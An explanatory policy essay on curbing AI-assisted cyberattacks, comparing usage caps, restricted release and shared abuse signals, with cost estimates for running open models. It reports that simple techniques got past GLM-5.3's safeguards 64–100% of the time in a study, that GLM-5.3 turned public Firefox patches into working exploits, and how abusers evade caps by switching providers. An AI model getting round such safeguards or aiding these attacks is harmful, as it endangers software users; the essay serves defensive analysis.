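Developers of open models can still make some misuse harder before releasing them. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the release. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so it kept most of the ability.

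### What a large open model costs to run

Hardware is itself a limit. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, points out that Kimi K3 needs serious hardware to run at scale. Its roughly 2.78 trillion parameters, at half a byte each, take up 1.39 terabytes of memory, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the chips cost $54 an hour, or about $39,000 a month, not counting any needed for the extra memory used to process queries.

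That would rule out most hobbyists who want a private copy all month, but not a criminal group. Someone who needs the model for one evening could rent the chips for a few hundred dollars.

Most people would find it cheaper to pay a company that hosts the model for many customers than to run a private copy. AISI estimated that running its simulated network attack with up to 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far in the attack than the others. Hosting companies can set caps too, but their customers can switch to a different host, and nobody can cap a private copy.

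The hardware barrier also falls over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year or less before.

### Are caps futile, or is delay worth having?

The argument that caps are futile is simple. Once an open model is as good as the capped one, abusers can switch to it, and only honest customers still feel the cap. It can be put in terms of the attacker's profit. Suppose a closed model gives a chance of success *q*₁ at a cost of *c*₁, an open model gives *q*₂ at *c*₂, and success is worth *G*. An attacker who cares only about money will switch if friction adds more than

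*k*\* = (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*G* − (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

to the cost of each attempt. Take the $85 and $46 from AISI's tests, and invent the rest: a prize of $10,000 and success rates of 30% and 20%. Then *k*\* is $961. Any friction above that sends the attacker to the open model, and the success rate falls from 30% to 20%. More friction achieves nothing further, so the most it can prevent is a third of the successes. If the open model's success rate rises to 30%, *k*\* becomes −$39, and the attacker prefers the open model even without friction.

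This argument is already strong for harms that don't need the best models. An open model can write a scam message or a fake comment well. Yet many abusers go to some trouble to use closed models. The dating-app studio paid resellers for Claude although it could have run a Chinese open model, which suggests that it valued quality or convenience.

The argument for delaying access applies to newer and more dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, to trusted defenders. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study published about five months later. By then GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and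 100% of the time in the study's simulated tests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that restricted release works, but the head start seems real. Its value depends on how many of those flaws defenders fixed, because finding a flaw protects nobody until users install an update. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A few months' delay helps much more if software companies also use it to deliver updates faster.

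People who work on open models dispute that withholding them helps defenders. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his argument that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

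Papadatos's point about hospitals is a good reason to value delay, but supports restricted access better than caps. Anthropic kept attackers away from Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone with a $500 monthly cap, and an attack had cost $1,000 as it did with GLM-5.3, an attacker could have run one attack every two months with one account, or one a month with two.

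### Shared signals and common limits

Providers could reduce displacement among closed models by telling one another about abusers. Suppose someone has accounts with three providers, and each has a 30% chance of detecting the abuse in a given month. If the providers work separately, the abuser has a 97% chance of keeping at least one account. If a detection by one leads all three to ban the user, that chance falls to

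0.7³ ≈ 34%

Sharing bans between providers also spreads mistakes. If three providers each wrongly flag 1% of innocent users, independently of one another, one in a million innocent users with accounts at all three would lose them all. If a flag at one provider led to bans at all three, about 3% would. A warning from another provider is therefore a better reason for an identity check than for an automatic ban.

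AI companies already share some information about misuse. After Anthropic banned the dating-app network, it passed its findings to the companies whose models had handled the other tasks, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded review. Sharing like this could produce the diffusion of benefit that criminologists observed, since one company's investigation can disrupt an operation on several services. Anthropic hasn't published what the other companies did with the information.

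A common usage cap would be harder to arrange. If three providers each allow 100 queries a day, one person can make 300. To enforce a joint limit of 100, the providers would have to recognise the same person on all three services. Personhood credentials are designed to prevent this by giving each service a different pseudonym for the same person. The providers could ask for one shared pseudonym, but this would also let them combine their records of what each person had asked.

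Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may treat an agreement among rivals to restrict what they sell as a cartel, whatever its purpose. Each provider also has a reason to stay out, since it could win customers annoyed by the others' caps. And abusers need only one capable provider outside the agreement. Zhipu and the other Chinese companies accused of distillation seem unlikely to join an agreement designed partly to stop them.

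Open models fall outside any such agreement. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it. A ban would not have removed the copies that people had already downloaded.

A provider can protect its own older models without anyone else's agreement. If Anthropic had put Fable's cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 4.6, Zhipu would have had one fewer substitute. But this works only until an open model catches up, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking exercises within four months.
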